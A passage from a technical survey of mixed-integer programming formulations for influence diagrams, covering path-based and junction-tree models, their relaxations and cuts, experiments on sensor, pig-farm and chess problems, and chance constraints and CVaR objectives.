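| 2 | 16 | 8 | 64 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 24 | 16,384 | 77 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 28 | 65,536 | 676 | 21 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 32 | 262,144 | 8,474 | 269 |
| 9 | 262,144 | 36 | 1,048,576 | no result | 1,727 |

The cut makes the solver about 11 times faster with four sensors and about 30 times faster with six to eight. This fits the explanation for the loose relaxation. Eight operators have 256 combinations of actions, so without the cut the probabilities in the relaxation can add up to 256. Solution times also vary widely between problems of the same size. With nine sensors and the cut, the standard deviation is 2,880 seconds, well above the average.

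The random data make many of the smaller problems easier than they look. A standing structure is worth 100, but each fortification costs at most 1, and one that costs c divides the probability of failure by e^c. If that probability is 0.4, a fortification costing 0.5 reduces it to 0.24, which raises the expected value by about 16. With only a few operators, the best plan is usually to fortify regardless of what the sensors report.

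The other test was the pig farm of Lauritzen and Nilsson, extended to longer periods. The strategy and path counts in this table follow from the structure of the problem:

| Months until sale | Treatment decisions | Strategies | Paths | Best value (kroner) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 128 | 764 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 3 | 64 | 1,024 | 727 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4 | 256 | 8,192 | 703 | 0.62 |
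| 6 | 5 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 686 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 6 | 4,096 | 524,288 | 674 | 617 |

Salo and colleagues describe the last row as a problem with seven decision periods and 16,384 strategies. This seems to be a mistake, because 727 kroner is the optimum for the original farm, which has three treatment decisions and sells its pigs after four months. The seven-month problem therefore has six decisions.

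### Why the times grow so fast

Each additional node with two states doubles the number of paths. A sensor adds a report and an action, which multiplies the number of paths by four. A month on the pig farm adds a health state, a test and a treatment, which multiplies it by eight. Solution times grow even faster, because the linear programs get larger and the solver has more binary variables to branch on. Going from six to seven months multiplied the solution time by 32. At that rate, solving the eight-month problem would take more than five hours.

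The two experiments had similar solution times for similar numbers of paths. With 65,536 paths, the solver took 19.5 seconds for the pig farm and 21 seconds for the sensors with the cut. With 524,288 paths, the pig farm took 617 seconds, which is between the times for eight and nine sensors. The number of strategies predicts solution time much less well, since the two problems with 65,536 paths have 1,024 and 16,384 strategies.

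The path model is more general than rolling back the decision tree, but it loses much of an influence diagram's compactness. For ten sensors and ten operators, the diagram's tables hold 6,186 entries, while the path model would need 4,194,304 path variables, one for every branch of the full tree.

Both experiments also use problems with fewer strategies than paths, and checking every strategy is faster for these. In the nine-sensor problem, the reports are independent once the load is fixed, and each fortification divides the probability of failure by a known factor, so evaluating a strategy takes about 18 multiplications. Evaluating all 262,144 strategies takes about five million, which a desktop computer finishes in a fraction of a second. The integer program took 29 minutes on average. The experiments show that the model finds optimal strategies without perfect recall, but the problems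 they use can be solved without the model.

Salo and colleagues acknowledge that their model has an advantage over listing strategies only when strategies greatly outnumber paths, which happens when decision makers have a lot of information. If four operators share all their reports, there are still 1,024 paths, but the number of strategies rises from 256 to 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The number of binary variables rises only from 16 to 128, and Salo and colleagues say a solver finds the optimum quickly. Dynamic programming would also be quick here, since it can choose the best of 16 combinations of actions separately for each of the 16 combinations of reports. The path model is more useful when the operators share only some of the reports, or when a constraint applies to the whole plan.

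A more convincing case is an industrial equipment inspection and maintenance problem that Alessandro Mancuso and three colleagues, including Salo, solved with the model. The diagram has seven chance nodes with five states each and two decisions with three alternatives each. Each decision depends on two chance nodes and so has 25 information states. The problem therefore has 703,125 paths and only 150 strategy variables, but 3⁵⁰ strategies, or about 7 × 10²³.

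Leaving out unlikely paths makes a large problem smaller. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the omitted paths can't contribute more to the expected utility than their total probability, so the error has a known limit. In the sensor problem, the cases in which both sensors are wrong have a total probability of 0.04. Leaving them out reduces the number of paths from 48 to 36. Following the sensors is still the best strategy in the reduced problem, and no strategy in the full problem can be worth more than 74.4. Salo and colleagues estimate that with eight sensors, 62% of the combinations of load and reports cover about 99% of the probability. The saving is modest, though, because removing 38% of the paths helps less than removing one two-state node.

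Very large models can also cause numerical problems, according to gamma-opt's *Computational Complexity*. Solvers treat a binary variable very slightly above zero as zero. In the path model, each path that the strategy rules out could then have a tiny positive probability, and these errors can add up over a million paths.

### Decisions that change later probabilities

Stochastic programming is the branch of optimization in which decisions alternate with uncertain events. Most of its models fix the probabilities of those events before the decision maker chooses anything, and Salo and colleagues found little earlier work on problems in which decisions change the probabilities. The path model needs no special treatment for such problems. In the sensor problem, for example, fortifying the structure changes the probability of failure. Each path specifies the actions as well as the events, so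 p(s) uses the table entry for those actions and is a fixed number.

The difference matters for companies choosing a portfolio of research projects, because the projects may influence the market the companies will later sell to. *Contingent Portfolio Programming for the Management of Risky Projects* (Gustafsson and Salo, 2005) introduced an integer programming method for portfolios whose decisions do not affect the uncertain events. In *Portfolio Optimization Models for Project Valuation*, Gustafsson (2005) explains that each project has its own decision tree, but the same chance events appear in all of them, so the method can account for correlations between the projects' results. Other constraints prevent the company from continuing a project it never started or spending money it does not have. With suitable measures of risk, the method can handle about 100 projects and 200 states of the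 world.

Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira, in *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty*, give an example with two projects and a budget of $100 million. Project A costs $10 million to start and $30 million to continue a year later. Project B costs $20 million to start and another $20 million to continue. The market can move up or down in each of two years, and a completed project pays out at the end of the second year:

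| Market in years 1 and 2 | Probability | Payoff from A ($ million) | Payoff from B ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 0.15 | 200 | 25 |
| up, down | 0.35 | 100 | 10 |
| down, up | 0.20 | 50 | 250 |
| down, down | 0.30 | 0 | 100 |

The original example also includes a penalty for risk. Without it, the company maximizes expected present value, at an interest rate of 8%, by starting both projects, then continuing A if the market goes up in the first year and B if it goes down. A is worth $31.8 million and B $39.3 million, for a total of $71.2 million.

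Now suppose that starting A raises the probability of an upward movement in the first year from 0.5 to 0.9, perhaps because A promotes a technology that the market then adopts. Starting both projects is now worth $57.2 million, while starting A alone is worth $65.3 million. The company should no longer start B, because B pays off mainly when the market goes down, and starting A makes that unlikely.

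The 2005 method cannot represent this effect because its objective multiplies the probability of an upward movement by the variable for continuing A. If that probability depends on whether the company starts A, the term becomes a product of two variables. The path model generalizes Contingent Portfolio Programming by allowing this dependence, since the decisions to start A and B are part of the path. An arrow from "start A" to the first market movement represents the dependence, and p(s) includes the factor 0.9 for paths in which A starts and 0.5 for the others. The example has four decisions and two market movements, each with two states, so it has at most 64 paths.

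### Portfolios with many projects

The direct approach is impractical for large portfolios. Each additional project adds two decisions and multiplies the number of paths by four, so ten projects would need 4,194,304 paths. For these portfolios, Salo and colleagues propose including only the projects' combined results in the influence diagram.

In the paper's example, a company first chooses technology projects that produce patents for a platform. The patents affect how competitive the platform is. Once the company knows the platform's competitiveness, it chooses projects to develop applications. The number of applications and the platform's competitiveness together affect its market share. The diagram has four nodes: the range for the number of patents, the competitiveness, the range for the number of applications, and the market share. If each node has three states, there are 81 paths however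 many projects the company can choose from, even though 30 candidate projects allow about a billion portfolios.

Separate binary variables represent the individual projects, and constraints connect them to the ranges. Let zᵢ equal 1 if the company aims for range i, which runs from qᵢ up to but not including qᵢ₊₁ patents. Let xᵢₜ equal 1 if it aims for that range and selects technology project t, which produces Oₜ patents. The main constraint is

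$$q_i-M(1-z_i)\ \le\ \sum_t O_t\,x_{it}\ \le\ q_{i+1}-\varepsilon+M(1-z_i)$$

If zᵢ is 1, the selected projects must produce a number of patents within the range. The small constant ε keeps the total below the start of the next range. If zᵢ is 0, the big-M terms disable both limits, and another constraint sets every xᵢₜ for that range to zero. The application projects have similar constraints, with separate variables for each range of patents and level of competitiveness, because the company knows both when it chooses these projects.

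The objective can still be written as a linear function, even though the cash flow on a path now depends on the project variables. Multiplying the cash flow by the strategy variables produces terms such as zᵢxᵢₜ, but xᵢₜ can be 1 only if zᵢ is 1, so the product always equals xᵢₜ and one can leave zᵢ out.

gamma-opt's *Contingent Portfolio Programming* works through a version with five technology projects and five application projects, whose costs and outputs are random numbers. With fewer than three patents, the platform becomes highly competitive with probability 1/6. With at least six, the probability is 1/2. The constraints can also make one project depend on another. In this version, the first application project is possible only if the company also carries out the first technology project.

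The best plan is to obtain at least six patents and then develop at least ten applications, however competitive the platform turns out to be. The probability of a high market share is then 56%, compared with 15% if the company aims for the lowest range both times. The expected utility is 1.71, but there is a 15% chance of a low market share, which leads to a loss of 1.24.

This program has 180 binary variables. Each additional technology project adds three and each additional application project adds 27, while the number of paths stays at 81. The main drawback is that the ranges are coarse. Three patents give the same probabilities as five, but a sixth raises the probability of high competitiveness from 1/3 to 1/2, so the solver may select a project merely because it takes the total across a boundary. Using a separate state for each number of patents from zero to eight would remove these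 jumps and increase the number of paths only to 243, but someone would then have to estimate the platform's prospects for each number.

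## Variables on clusters of nodes: the junction tree model of 2019

The path model has a variable for every complete course of events, so each node added to the diagram multiplies its size. But each table in the diagram involves only a few nodes. In the sensor problem, the probability of failure depends only on the load and the two actions, and the second report depends only on the load. In *Mathematical programming for influence diagrams*, Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2019) proposed an integer program whose variables are the probabilities of small groups of nodes like these. They posted the paper in February 2019, revised it that July and published it in a journal in 2020.

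### When the decision maker sees the true state

The model extends a linear program for Markov decision processes. Parmentier and colleagues trace that program to a 1963 paper by F. d'Epenoux on production and inventory. The pig farm becomes a Markov decision process if the breeder can see each month whether the pig is ill, instead of relying on a test.

The obvious variable for month 2 would be the probability of treating an ill pig. But the share of pigs that are both ill and treated is that probability times the share that are ill, which itself depends on the rule for month 1. The result is a product of two unknowns. The linear program avoids the product by using the joint share as the variable. Write μ₂(ill, treat) for the share of pigs that are ill and get an injection in month 2. With s for this month's health, a for the treatment and s′ for next month's health, the constraints are

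$$\sum_a \mu_t(s,a)=\mu_t(s)$$

$$\mu_t(s,a,s')=\mu_t(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_t(s,a,s')=\mu_{t+1}(s')$$

The first constraint divides the pigs in each state of health between treatment and no treatment. The second applies the table for next month's health, and the third adds up the pigs that arrive in each state. All three are linear because the table entries are known numbers. The objective, the average sale price minus the average cost of injections, is also linear.

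The program needs no binary variables. In its best solution, the breeder treats no pigs in month 1. In month 2, 27% of pigs are ill, and the breeder treats all the ill ones. The breeder does the same in month 3, when 28.1% are ill, and 28.4% are ill at the time of sale. A pig sells for 801 kroner on average, and injections cost an average of 55 per pig, which leaves 746. Dividing μ₂(ill, treat) by μ₂(ill) gives the probability of treating an ill pig in month 2, which is 1.

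The real breeder sees only the test result, and so has to treat ill and healthy pigs alike if they test the same. A program with variables for health, test and treatment together would need a constraint to enforce this:

$$\mu(\text{health},\text{test},\text{treat})=\mu(\text{health},\text{test})\times z(\text{treat}\mid\text{test})$$

The right side is again a product of two unknowns. The rest of the model mainly concerns how to handle this product and which groups of nodes need variables.

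### Building the tree

Parmentier and colleagues start from a junction tree, the arrangement of overlapping clusters already used in dynamic programming. They choose one cluster as the root and point all the links away from it. Each node's first cluster is the one closest to the root that contains the node. In a rooted junction tree, this cluster must also contain the node's information set. Their model uses trees in which each cluster is the first cluster of exactly one node, so there are as many clusters as nodes.

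Each successive cluster outwards from the root adds one new node and also contains every node that the new node's table or rule refers to. Multiplying all these tables and rules together gives the probability of any complete course of events, although no single variable represents that whole course. Parmentier and colleagues prove that if every cluster is consistent with its own table or rule, and neighboring clusters agree, the clusters determine exactly one distribution for the whole diagram. An ordinary junction tree does not guarantee this, because its clusters can agree with each other and still allow a dependence that the diagram rules out.

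To build the tree, list the nodes so that every arrow runs forwards, and work through the list from the end:

1. Put the node and its information set in a cluster.
2. Add the contents of any clusters already linked to this one, leaving out the nodes for which they were built.
3. Link the cluster to that of the latest other node it contains.

For the sensor problem, take the order L, R1, A1, R2, A2, F:

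| Node | Information set | Added from the later cluster | Cluster | Combinations of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | L, A1, A2 | none | L, A1, A2, F | 16 |
| A2 | R2 | L, A1 | L, A1, R2, A2 | 16 |
| R2 | L | A1 | L, A1, R2 | 8 |
| A1 | R1 | L | L, R1, A1 | 8 |
| R1 | L | none | L, R1 | 4 |
| L | none | none | L | 2 |

The result is a chain that starts at L and ends at F. The utility depends on A1, A2 and F, which are all in the last cluster, so it doesn't need a separate one. The six clusters have 54 combinations of states in total, compared with 64 paths. The number is smaller because the clusters leave out R1 after operator 1 has acted, since no later node depends directly on it.

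Fifty-four is only slightly fewer than 64, but the difference grows quickly in the pig farm problem as months are added. *Risk-averse decision strategies for influence diagrams using rooted junction trees* (Herrala, Terho and Oliveira, 2024) uses the pig farm as its running example. Each cluster contains at most three nodes, such as the health, test and treatment in month 3. The four-month farm has 62 combinations, and each further month adds 20. The seven-month farm has 122, while the path model needs 524,288 path variables.

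### The constraints

Write K(j) for the cluster of node j, and μⱼ for the probabilities of its combinations of states. Let μ̄ⱼ be the same probabilities with the states of j added together, which describe the cluster just before j enters. The constraints are

$$\mu_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{s_{K(j)}}\mu_j(s_{K(j)})=1\quad\text{for every node } j$$

$$\sum_{K(i)\setminus K(j)}\mu_i=\sum_{K(j)\setminus K(i)}\mu_j\quad\text{for every pair of linked clusters}$$

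$$\mu_j(s_{K(j)})=\bar\mu_j(s_{K(j)\setminus j})\,P(s_j\mid s_{I(j)})\quad\text{for every chance node } j$$

$$\mu_j(s_{K(j)})=\bar\mu_j(s_{K(j)\setminus j})\,z(s_j\mid s_{I(j)})\quad\text{for every decision node } j$$

The strategy variables z are binary, as in the path model. The second line requires linked clusters to give the same probabilities for the nodes they share. For example, the clusters of A1 and R2 both contain L and A1. Summing the first cluster's probabilities over R1 and the second's over R2 must give the same probability that the load is high and operator 1 fortifies.

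If both operators follow their sensors, the cluster of A1 assigns 0.4 to a high load, a high reading and a fortification, and 0.1 to a high load, a low reading and no fortification. The two clusters then both assign a total of 0.4 to a high load with a fortification by operator 1. The table for R2 divides this into 0.32 for a high second reading and 0.08 for a low one. Operator 2 fortifies only after a high reading, so the last cluster assigns 0.32 to a high load with two fortifications, of which 0.032 ends in failure. The expected utility, calculated from the 16 numbers in that cluster, is 72.6.

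Only the last constraint multiplies two variables. Herrala and colleagues point out that solvers such as Gurobi can handle it directly as an on-off condition when z is binary. The alternative is a set of inequalities that take their name from a 1976 paper by Garth McCormick. If b is an upper limit on μ̄, they are

$$\mu\le b\,z,\qquad \mu\le\bar\mu,\qquad \mu\ge\bar\mu-b\,(1-z)$$

With b = 1, these are the constraints de Campos and Ji used for their products. They are exact for any valid b as long as z is binary.

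A probability can't exceed 1, so b = 1 is always valid, but with this bound the relaxation doesn't stop a decision maker from using information they don't have. Suppose operator 1 fortifies exactly when the load is high, whatever the sensor reads. After a low reading the load is high with probability 0.2, so z(fortify | low) is 0.2. A high load with a low reading has probability 0.1, and operator 1 always fortifies in that case, so μ is 0.1. The first inequality holds because it only requires 0.1 to be at most 1 × 0.2, and the other two hold as well.

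In the July preprint, Parmentier and colleagues prove that when b = 1, any cluster probabilities that satisfy the other constraints also satisfy McCormick's inequalities for some fractional z. The inequalities therefore have no effect until the solver starts to branch.

A smaller b can rule out the clairvoyant operator. The combination of a high load and a low reading never has a probability above 0.1, so b can be 0.1. The clairvoyant operator then violates the first inequality, which would require 0.1 to be at most 0.02. The preprint gives a dynamic programming method for calculating valid values of b below 1. If every b is set to the highest probability that any strategy can produce, the relaxation of the sensor problem has the value 74.1, the same as the bound from the tightened version of de Campos and Ji's program.

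### Cuts from conditional independence

Parmentier and colleagues also add equations that rule out clairvoyance. Some conditional probabilities are the same under every strategy, so one can calculate them in advance and require solutions of the relaxation to match them.

Take the cluster of A1, which contains L, R1 and A1. Once operator 1's reading is known, operator 1's action gives no further information about the load, because the reading is all that the operator had to go on. After a high reading, the load is high with probability 0.8 whether or not the operator fortifies. So one can add

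$$\mu(\text{high load},\text{high},a_1)=0.8\,\bigl[\mu(\text{high load},\text{high},a_1)+\mu(\text{low load},\text{high},a_1)\bigr]$$

for both actions, and the corresponding equation with 0.2 for a low reading. These equations are linear. Every real strategy satisfies them, and the clairvoyant operator violates them.

The cluster of A2 contains L, A1, R2 and A2, and no such equation exists for it. How much operator 1's action reveals about the load depends on operator 1's rule. If operator 1 follows the sensor, a fortification raises the probability of a high load from 0.5 to 0.8, before accounting for the second reading. If operator 1 always fortifies, the action reveals nothing. Since operator 1's reading is not in this cluster, there is no fixed probability to put into an equation.

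For a general diagram, the graph shows which cuts are available. As in the test for the relevance graph, each decision gets an imaginary node for its choice of rule. A second test then checks, for each node in a decision's cluster, whether the imaginary nodes could still carry information about it once the states of the rest of the cluster are known. If they couldn't, the node belongs to the largest set whose probabilities, given the rest of the cluster, don't depend on the strategy. One ordinary probability calculation, with the decision makers choosing at random, gives the probabilities for the cuts. In the experiments, finding the cuts took very little time compared with solving the programs.

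Parmentier and colleagues add these cuts only for the clusters of decisions. They call this a heuristic compromise, since cuts for other sets of nodes might also help but would make the program larger.

### What each relaxation corresponds to

Parmentier and colleagues prove that, with b = 1, the bound from the linear relaxation without cuts equals the value of an influence diagram in which every decision maker sees all the other nodes in the decision's cluster. With the cuts, the bound equals the value of a diagram in which each decision maker sees all of those nodes except the ones that passed the test above.

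In the sensor problem without cuts, both operators know the load, so the bound is 80, the value with perfect information.

With the cuts, operator 1 sees only the first report, while operator 2 still knows the load and operator 1's action. Operator 2 then fortifies only if the load is high and operator 1 has already fortified. Knowing this, operator 1 compares the following expected utilities:

| First reading | Operator 1 fortifies | Operator 1 does nothing |
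|---|---|---|
| high | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 85 = **65** | 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 |
| low | 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 85 = 80 | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 100 = **88** |

The two readings are equally likely, so the bound is (65 + 88)/2 = 76.5.

Larger clusters can improve the bound further. Suppose that R1 stays in the tree until operator 2 has acted. The cluster of A2 then contains L, R1, R2, A1 and A2. Once both readings are known, neither action gives any further information about the load, so a cut becomes available for operator 2. In the corresponding diagram, operator 2 sees both reports and operator 1's action, but not the load:

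| Relaxation, with b = 1 | Operator 1 sees | Operator 2 sees | Cluster variables | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cuts | load, report 1 | load, report 2, action 1 | 54 | 80.0 |
| cuts | report 1 | load, report 2, action 1 | 54 | 76.5 |
| cuts and larger clusters | report 1 | both reports, action 1 | 78 | 75.0 |

The true optimum is 72.6, and the bound of 76.5 is close enough to keep branching short. With the cuts and the smaller tree, basic branch and bound solves only five linear programs, compared with seven for de Campos and Ji's program and 31 for the path model. Once the solver has fixed both of operator 2's choices, solving the relaxation gives operator 1's best rule without further branching.

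The pig farm has the same trade-off. In the tree with 62 variables, the relaxation lets the breeder see the pig's current health, so the bound is 746 kroner, as in the Markov decision process. Including each month's health and treatment in the cluster for the next month's decision takes 134 variables. The breeder in the relaxation then knows last month's health and treatment and this month's test result, and the bound falls to 732, the figure that Lauritzen and Nilsson obtained by adding arrows to the diagram. The best real strategy earns 727.

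Khaled and colleagues had already used better-informed diagrams to supply bounds for branch and bound. Parmentier and colleagues show that their relaxation can match or improve on any such bound, provided that the enlarged diagram is soluble. One builds the tree for the enlarged diagram and then uses it for the original one. For example, the tree with 78 variables suits the shared-report problem, whose optimum of 75.8 is an upper bound for operators who don't share. On the original problem, the same tree gives a tighter bound of 75.0, because the cuts also account for operator 1 never seeing the second report.

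### Why soluble diagrams need no binary variables

If the operators share their reports and operator 2 sees operator 1's action, the diagram is soluble. In the tree with 78 variables, each operator then has exactly the information the real operator would have, and the relaxation's value is the true optimum, 75.8. The relaxation of de Campos and Ji's program does not give the true optimum.

Parmentier and colleagues prove that the same is possible for every soluble diagram. Their method first orders the decisions using the relevance graph, which shows where the best rule for one decision may depend on the rule for another. It then puts each chance node ahead of every decision that can't affect it, and builds the tree from this order. With the cuts in place, the linear constraints allow only cluster probabilities that some strategy, possibly a randomized one, produces. Deterministic strategies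 are enough to reach the maximum, so the solver can drop the binary variables and McCormick's inequalities.

A coin toss shows why this fails for other diagrams. Suppose the two operators agree to toss a coin, and both fortify if it lands heads and both do nothing if it lands tails. The cluster probabilities are then halfway between those of "always fortify" and "never fortify". Any region defined by linear constraints that contains two points also contains the point halfway between them, so a linear program that allows both strategies must also allow the coin-toss strategy.

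Operators who share everything can imitate the coin, because operator 1 can choose at random and operator 2 can see the action and copy it. If the two operators see only their own sensors, their actions are independent once the load is fixed, so they can't always match while each action still occurs half the time. The linear program therefore allows coordination that the real operators don't have, and binary variables are needed to exclude it.

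The preprint uses a dice game to show that the problem also arises when one player's choice affects what the other sees. The first player secretly picks 1 or 2 before a three-sided die is rolled. The second player hears only whether the die matched the pick, and then names 1 or 2 or passes. If the players agree always to use 1, or always to use 2, the second player never names a wrong number. A linear program that allows both agreements also allows an even mixture of them, in which the second player sometimes names 1 and sometimes 2 and is never wrong, although nobody could do this without knowing the first player's pick.

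Parmentier and colleagues prove that every diagram that is not soluble has this difficulty for some choice of numbers in its tables, whichever junction tree one uses. Their theorem describes solubility geometrically: a diagram is soluble if and only if a set of linear constraints can describe its strategies exactly, whatever the numbers in its tables.

For most soluble diagrams this has limited practical use, since single policy update already finds the best strategy in one pass. It matters more for the rest, because it shows that the binary variables are there to stop decision makers from using information they don't have.

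### Experiments with up to 10²⁰⁰ strategies

Parmentier and colleagues tested the model on two kinds of problem, each lasting 20 periods and represented by a diagram that is not soluble. In the first, Alice wants to play chess against Bob for a coin every day. Her confidence and mental fitness affect her demeanor, which is all Bob sees when he decides whether to accept. The result of the game affects her confidence the next day. In the second, a maintenance problem, the decision maker gets one noisy observation of a machine in each period and forgets the earlier ones.

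They drew the probabilities and rewards at random and gave the solver an hour for each problem, starting from the strategy found by single policy update. For the maintenance problem they used the larger clusters, because with the smaller ones the cuts give no improvement over a decision maker who sees the machine's true state. The gap in this table is the difference between the relaxation's bound and the best strategy found, as a percentage of the bound. All the rows use b = 1:

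| Problem | Strategies | Gap without cuts | Gap with cuts | Solved without cuts | Solved with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chess | 10⁶⁹ | 6.33% | 1.30% | 52% | 68% |
| chess | 10⁹³ | 5.69% | 1.02% | 27% | 45% |
| chess | 10²⁰⁰ | 6.85% | 1.54% | 2% | 14% |
| maintenance | 10⁶⁹ | 8.64% | 2.33% | 8% | 36% |
| maintenance | 10⁹³ | 9.66% | 2.54% | 10% | 20% |
| maintenance | 10²⁰⁰ | 10.99% | 3.32% | 4% | 8% |

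According to the paper, the figures are averages over 50 problems of each size. But a share of 27% or 45% is impossible with 50 problems, so some rows probably cover fewer than 50.

The cuts remove roughly 70% to 80% of the gap, much more than smaller values of b do. For chess problems with 10⁶⁹ strategies, smaller values of b lower the gap from 6.33% to 5.73% without the cuts, and from 1.30% to 1.20% with them. In the sensor problem, by contrast, the smallest valid values of b gave a better bound than the cuts did.

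The effect on solution times is harder to judge. On ten smaller chess problems in the preprint, with 10⁴⁸ strategies, the cuts lowered the average gap from 5.18% to 1.00% and the average time from 299 to 77 seconds. The preprint's text reports a hundredfold time saving for chess, but its table shows about fivefold at best, and the claim does not appear in the journal version. In the journal's results for 10⁶⁹ strategies, the average time falls only from 1,826 to 1,405 seconds. One reason for the difference is that the preprint uses a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the problems that run for the full hour.

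In the chess problems, the integer program's best strategy was less than 0.1% better than the one from single policy update, which is about ten times faster. In the maintenance problems of the sizes shown here, the improvement was between 1% and 2%. For chess, then, the main benefit of the integer program is its guarantee of how close a strategy is to the best possible. Even with 10²⁰⁰ possible strategies, the solver could show after an hour of computing that its strategy was within about 1% of the best on average.

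### How the size grows

The size of the program depends little on the number of strategies. In the largest chess problems in the table, Alice's demeanor has ten levels, Bob has ten alternatives, and every other node has three states. The largest cluster holds Alice's confidence, fitness and demeanor and Bob's decision, which makes 3 × 3 × 10 × 10 = 900 combinations. Together, the clusters for 20 days have about 26,000 combinations, and the program has 2,000 strategy variables. The path model would need about 10⁶⁸ path variables for the same problem.

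What matters is the size of the clusters. Parmentier and colleagues measure it by the rooted treewidth, which is the treewidth calculated with rooted junction trees only. If a diagram has n nodes with at most κ states each, and its rooted treewidth is ω, the largest cluster of its best tree has ω + 1 nodes, and the numbers of variables and constraints grow at most in proportion to

$$n\,\kappa^{\,\omega+1}$$

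Doubling the number of periods therefore only doubles the size of the program, as in the pig farm problem, but adding one more node to the largest clusters multiplies their size by up to κ. The chess problem has a rooted treewidth of three and the maintenance problem has one of two, at least before the clusters are enlarged for the cuts.

With ten sensors and ten operators, the failure node depends on ten actions and the load, so its cluster contains 12 nodes. The whole tree has 16,374 combinations, far fewer than the path model's 4,194,304 and less than three times the 6,186 entries in the diagram's tables. But the number of combinations still roughly doubles with each additional operator.

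Drawing the diagram differently can prevent this. If the risk of failure depends only on how many operators fortify, as it does in the two-sensor problem, one can add nodes for the running count. Each cluster then includes the count so far instead of all the earlier actions, and has at most four nodes. This reduces the ten-operator problem to 2,466 combinations without changing the strategies or the expected utilities.

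Rooted treewidth can also be much larger than ordinary treewidth. If two nodes have a common descendant, their first clusters must lie on the same branch of the rooted tree. For example, in a knockout tournament with 1,024 players, the winner of each match depends on the winners of two earlier ones. An ordinary junction tree needs only three nodes per cluster. In a rooted one, all the clusters form a single chain because every match leads to the final, and the clusters have to include each result until the next match that depends on it is added. If the construction finishes one half of each part of the draw before starting the other, the largest cluster contains 12 nodes.

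Parmentier and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that decisions in diagrams of this shape tend to depend on each other in large cycles, which is hard for any method. They expect their model to work well for processes that repeat over time and for large organizations with several levels of decisions, such as a political party whose national committee divides money among regional committees, which divide it among local ones. Influence in such a party spreads outwards from one starting point, so the branches can have separate clusters.

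Many diagrams have neither structure, and their nodes may have many states. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the junction tree model performs very well on repeating problems. In the paper's tests on turbine maintenance, which has no repetition, the model ran out of memory once the chance nodes had five states each.

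## Budgets, chance constraints and risk measures, 2019 to 2025

An integer program for an influence diagram can include constraints on the whole plan, such as a limit on the probability of failure, and can optimize objectives other than expected utility, such as the average of the worst outcomes. Salo and colleagues included both in their path model from its first preprint in 2019. The junction tree model of Parmentier and colleagues handled only expected utility until Herrala and colleagues extended it in a 2024 preprint, published in a journal in 2025.

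### Limits on the whole plan

Suppose a regulator requires the structure in the two-sensor problem to fail with probability at most 0.10. This is a chance constraint, meaning a limit on the probability of some unwanted event. In the path model π(s) is the probability of path s under the chosen strategy, so the limit takes one linear inequality:

$$\sum_{s\in B}\pi(s)\le\beta$$

B is the set of unwanted paths, here those in which the structure fails, and β is 0.10. Four of the 16 strategies and their mirror images are enough to follow what happens:

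| Strategy | Expected utility | Probability of failure | Average spending | Highest spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never fortify | 70.0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| both follow their sensors | 72.6 | 0.124 | 15 | 30 |
| one follows, the other always fortifies | 68.5 | 0.090 | 22.5 | 30 |
| always fortify | 65.0 | 0.050 | 30 | 30 |

The limit rules out following both sensors. In the best remaining strategy, one operator follows a sensor and the other always fortifies, which lowers expected utility by 4.1 points.

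This works only if the model counts every failure, which the probability cut ensures. Without the cut, if 30 is added to every utility and the path variables have only upper limits, the solver could leave out the failures after two fortifications, calculate a failure probability of 0.092 for following both sensors, and accept that strategy.

Hankimaa and colleagues treat a budget as a chance constraint with β = 0, which forbids any path that costs too much. If the operators may never spend more than 15 between them, no path may contain two fortifications. Neither operator can see what the other does, so one of them must never fortify, and the best strategy is for both to do nothing, worth 70. A cap of 15 on average spending is a different constraint:

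$$\sum_{s\in S}\pi(s)\,c(s)\le 15$$

where c(s) is the spending on path s. Following both sensors just meets it, because each operator fortifies half the time. The choice between the two kinds of budget is worth 2.6 points here.

Logical conditions take the same form as the strict budget. Terho and colleagues give the example of equipment that must be bought before it is used. In Herrala and colleagues' example, a pig breeder wants to give no pig more than two injections because of side effects. The breeder's best strategy already meets this limit, since it never treats in the first month. With a limit of one injection, the best strategy is to treat only in the third month, after a positive test, which earns 724 kroner per pig instead of 727. Without records for individual pigs, the breeder can enforce the limit only through the choice of treatment rules.

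### The worst fifth of outcomes

A decision maker may care more about bad outcomes than about the average. Value-at-risk at level α is the outcome at the edge of the worst share α of cases:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=\sup\{t:\ P(U\le t)<\alpha\}$$

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within that worst share.

If both operators follow their sensors, the structure fails with probability 0.124. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of cases therefore consists of all the failures and, with probability 0.076, successes worth 70. Value-at-risk is 70 and CVaR is 15.8. If both always fortify, the worst fifth consists of failures worth −30, with probability 0.05, and successes worth 70, with probability 0.15. Value-at-risk is still 70 even though failures are less than half as likely, but CVaR rises to 45, the highest of any strategy. CVaR is 28.75 if one operator follows their sensor and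 the other always fortifies, and 0 if neither ever fortifies.

Single policy update does not work unchanged with this objective, because it picks the best alternative separately for each information state, and with CVaR those choices depend on each other even within one operator's rule. Suppose operator 2 always fortifies. If operator 1 fortifies after a high reading, also fortifying after a low reading raises CVaR from 28.75 to 45. If operator 1 does nothing after a high reading, fortifying after a low reading lowers CVaR from −15 to −15.75.

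Salo and colleagues put the calculation into the integer program with two extra binary variables for each path. Herrala and colleagues use two for each possible value of the total utility instead. In the sensor problem this means 12 binary variables rather than 128, because the 64 paths have only six different utilities. Let q(u) be the probability of ending with utility u, which is a sum of path probabilities, and let η be a variable that will equal value-at-risk. The constraints are

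$$\eta-u\le M\lambda(u),\qquad \eta-u\ge(M+\varepsilon)\lambda(u)-M$$

$$\eta-u\le(M+\varepsilon)\bar\lambda(u)-\varepsilon,\qquad \eta-u\ge M(\bar\lambda(u)-1)$$

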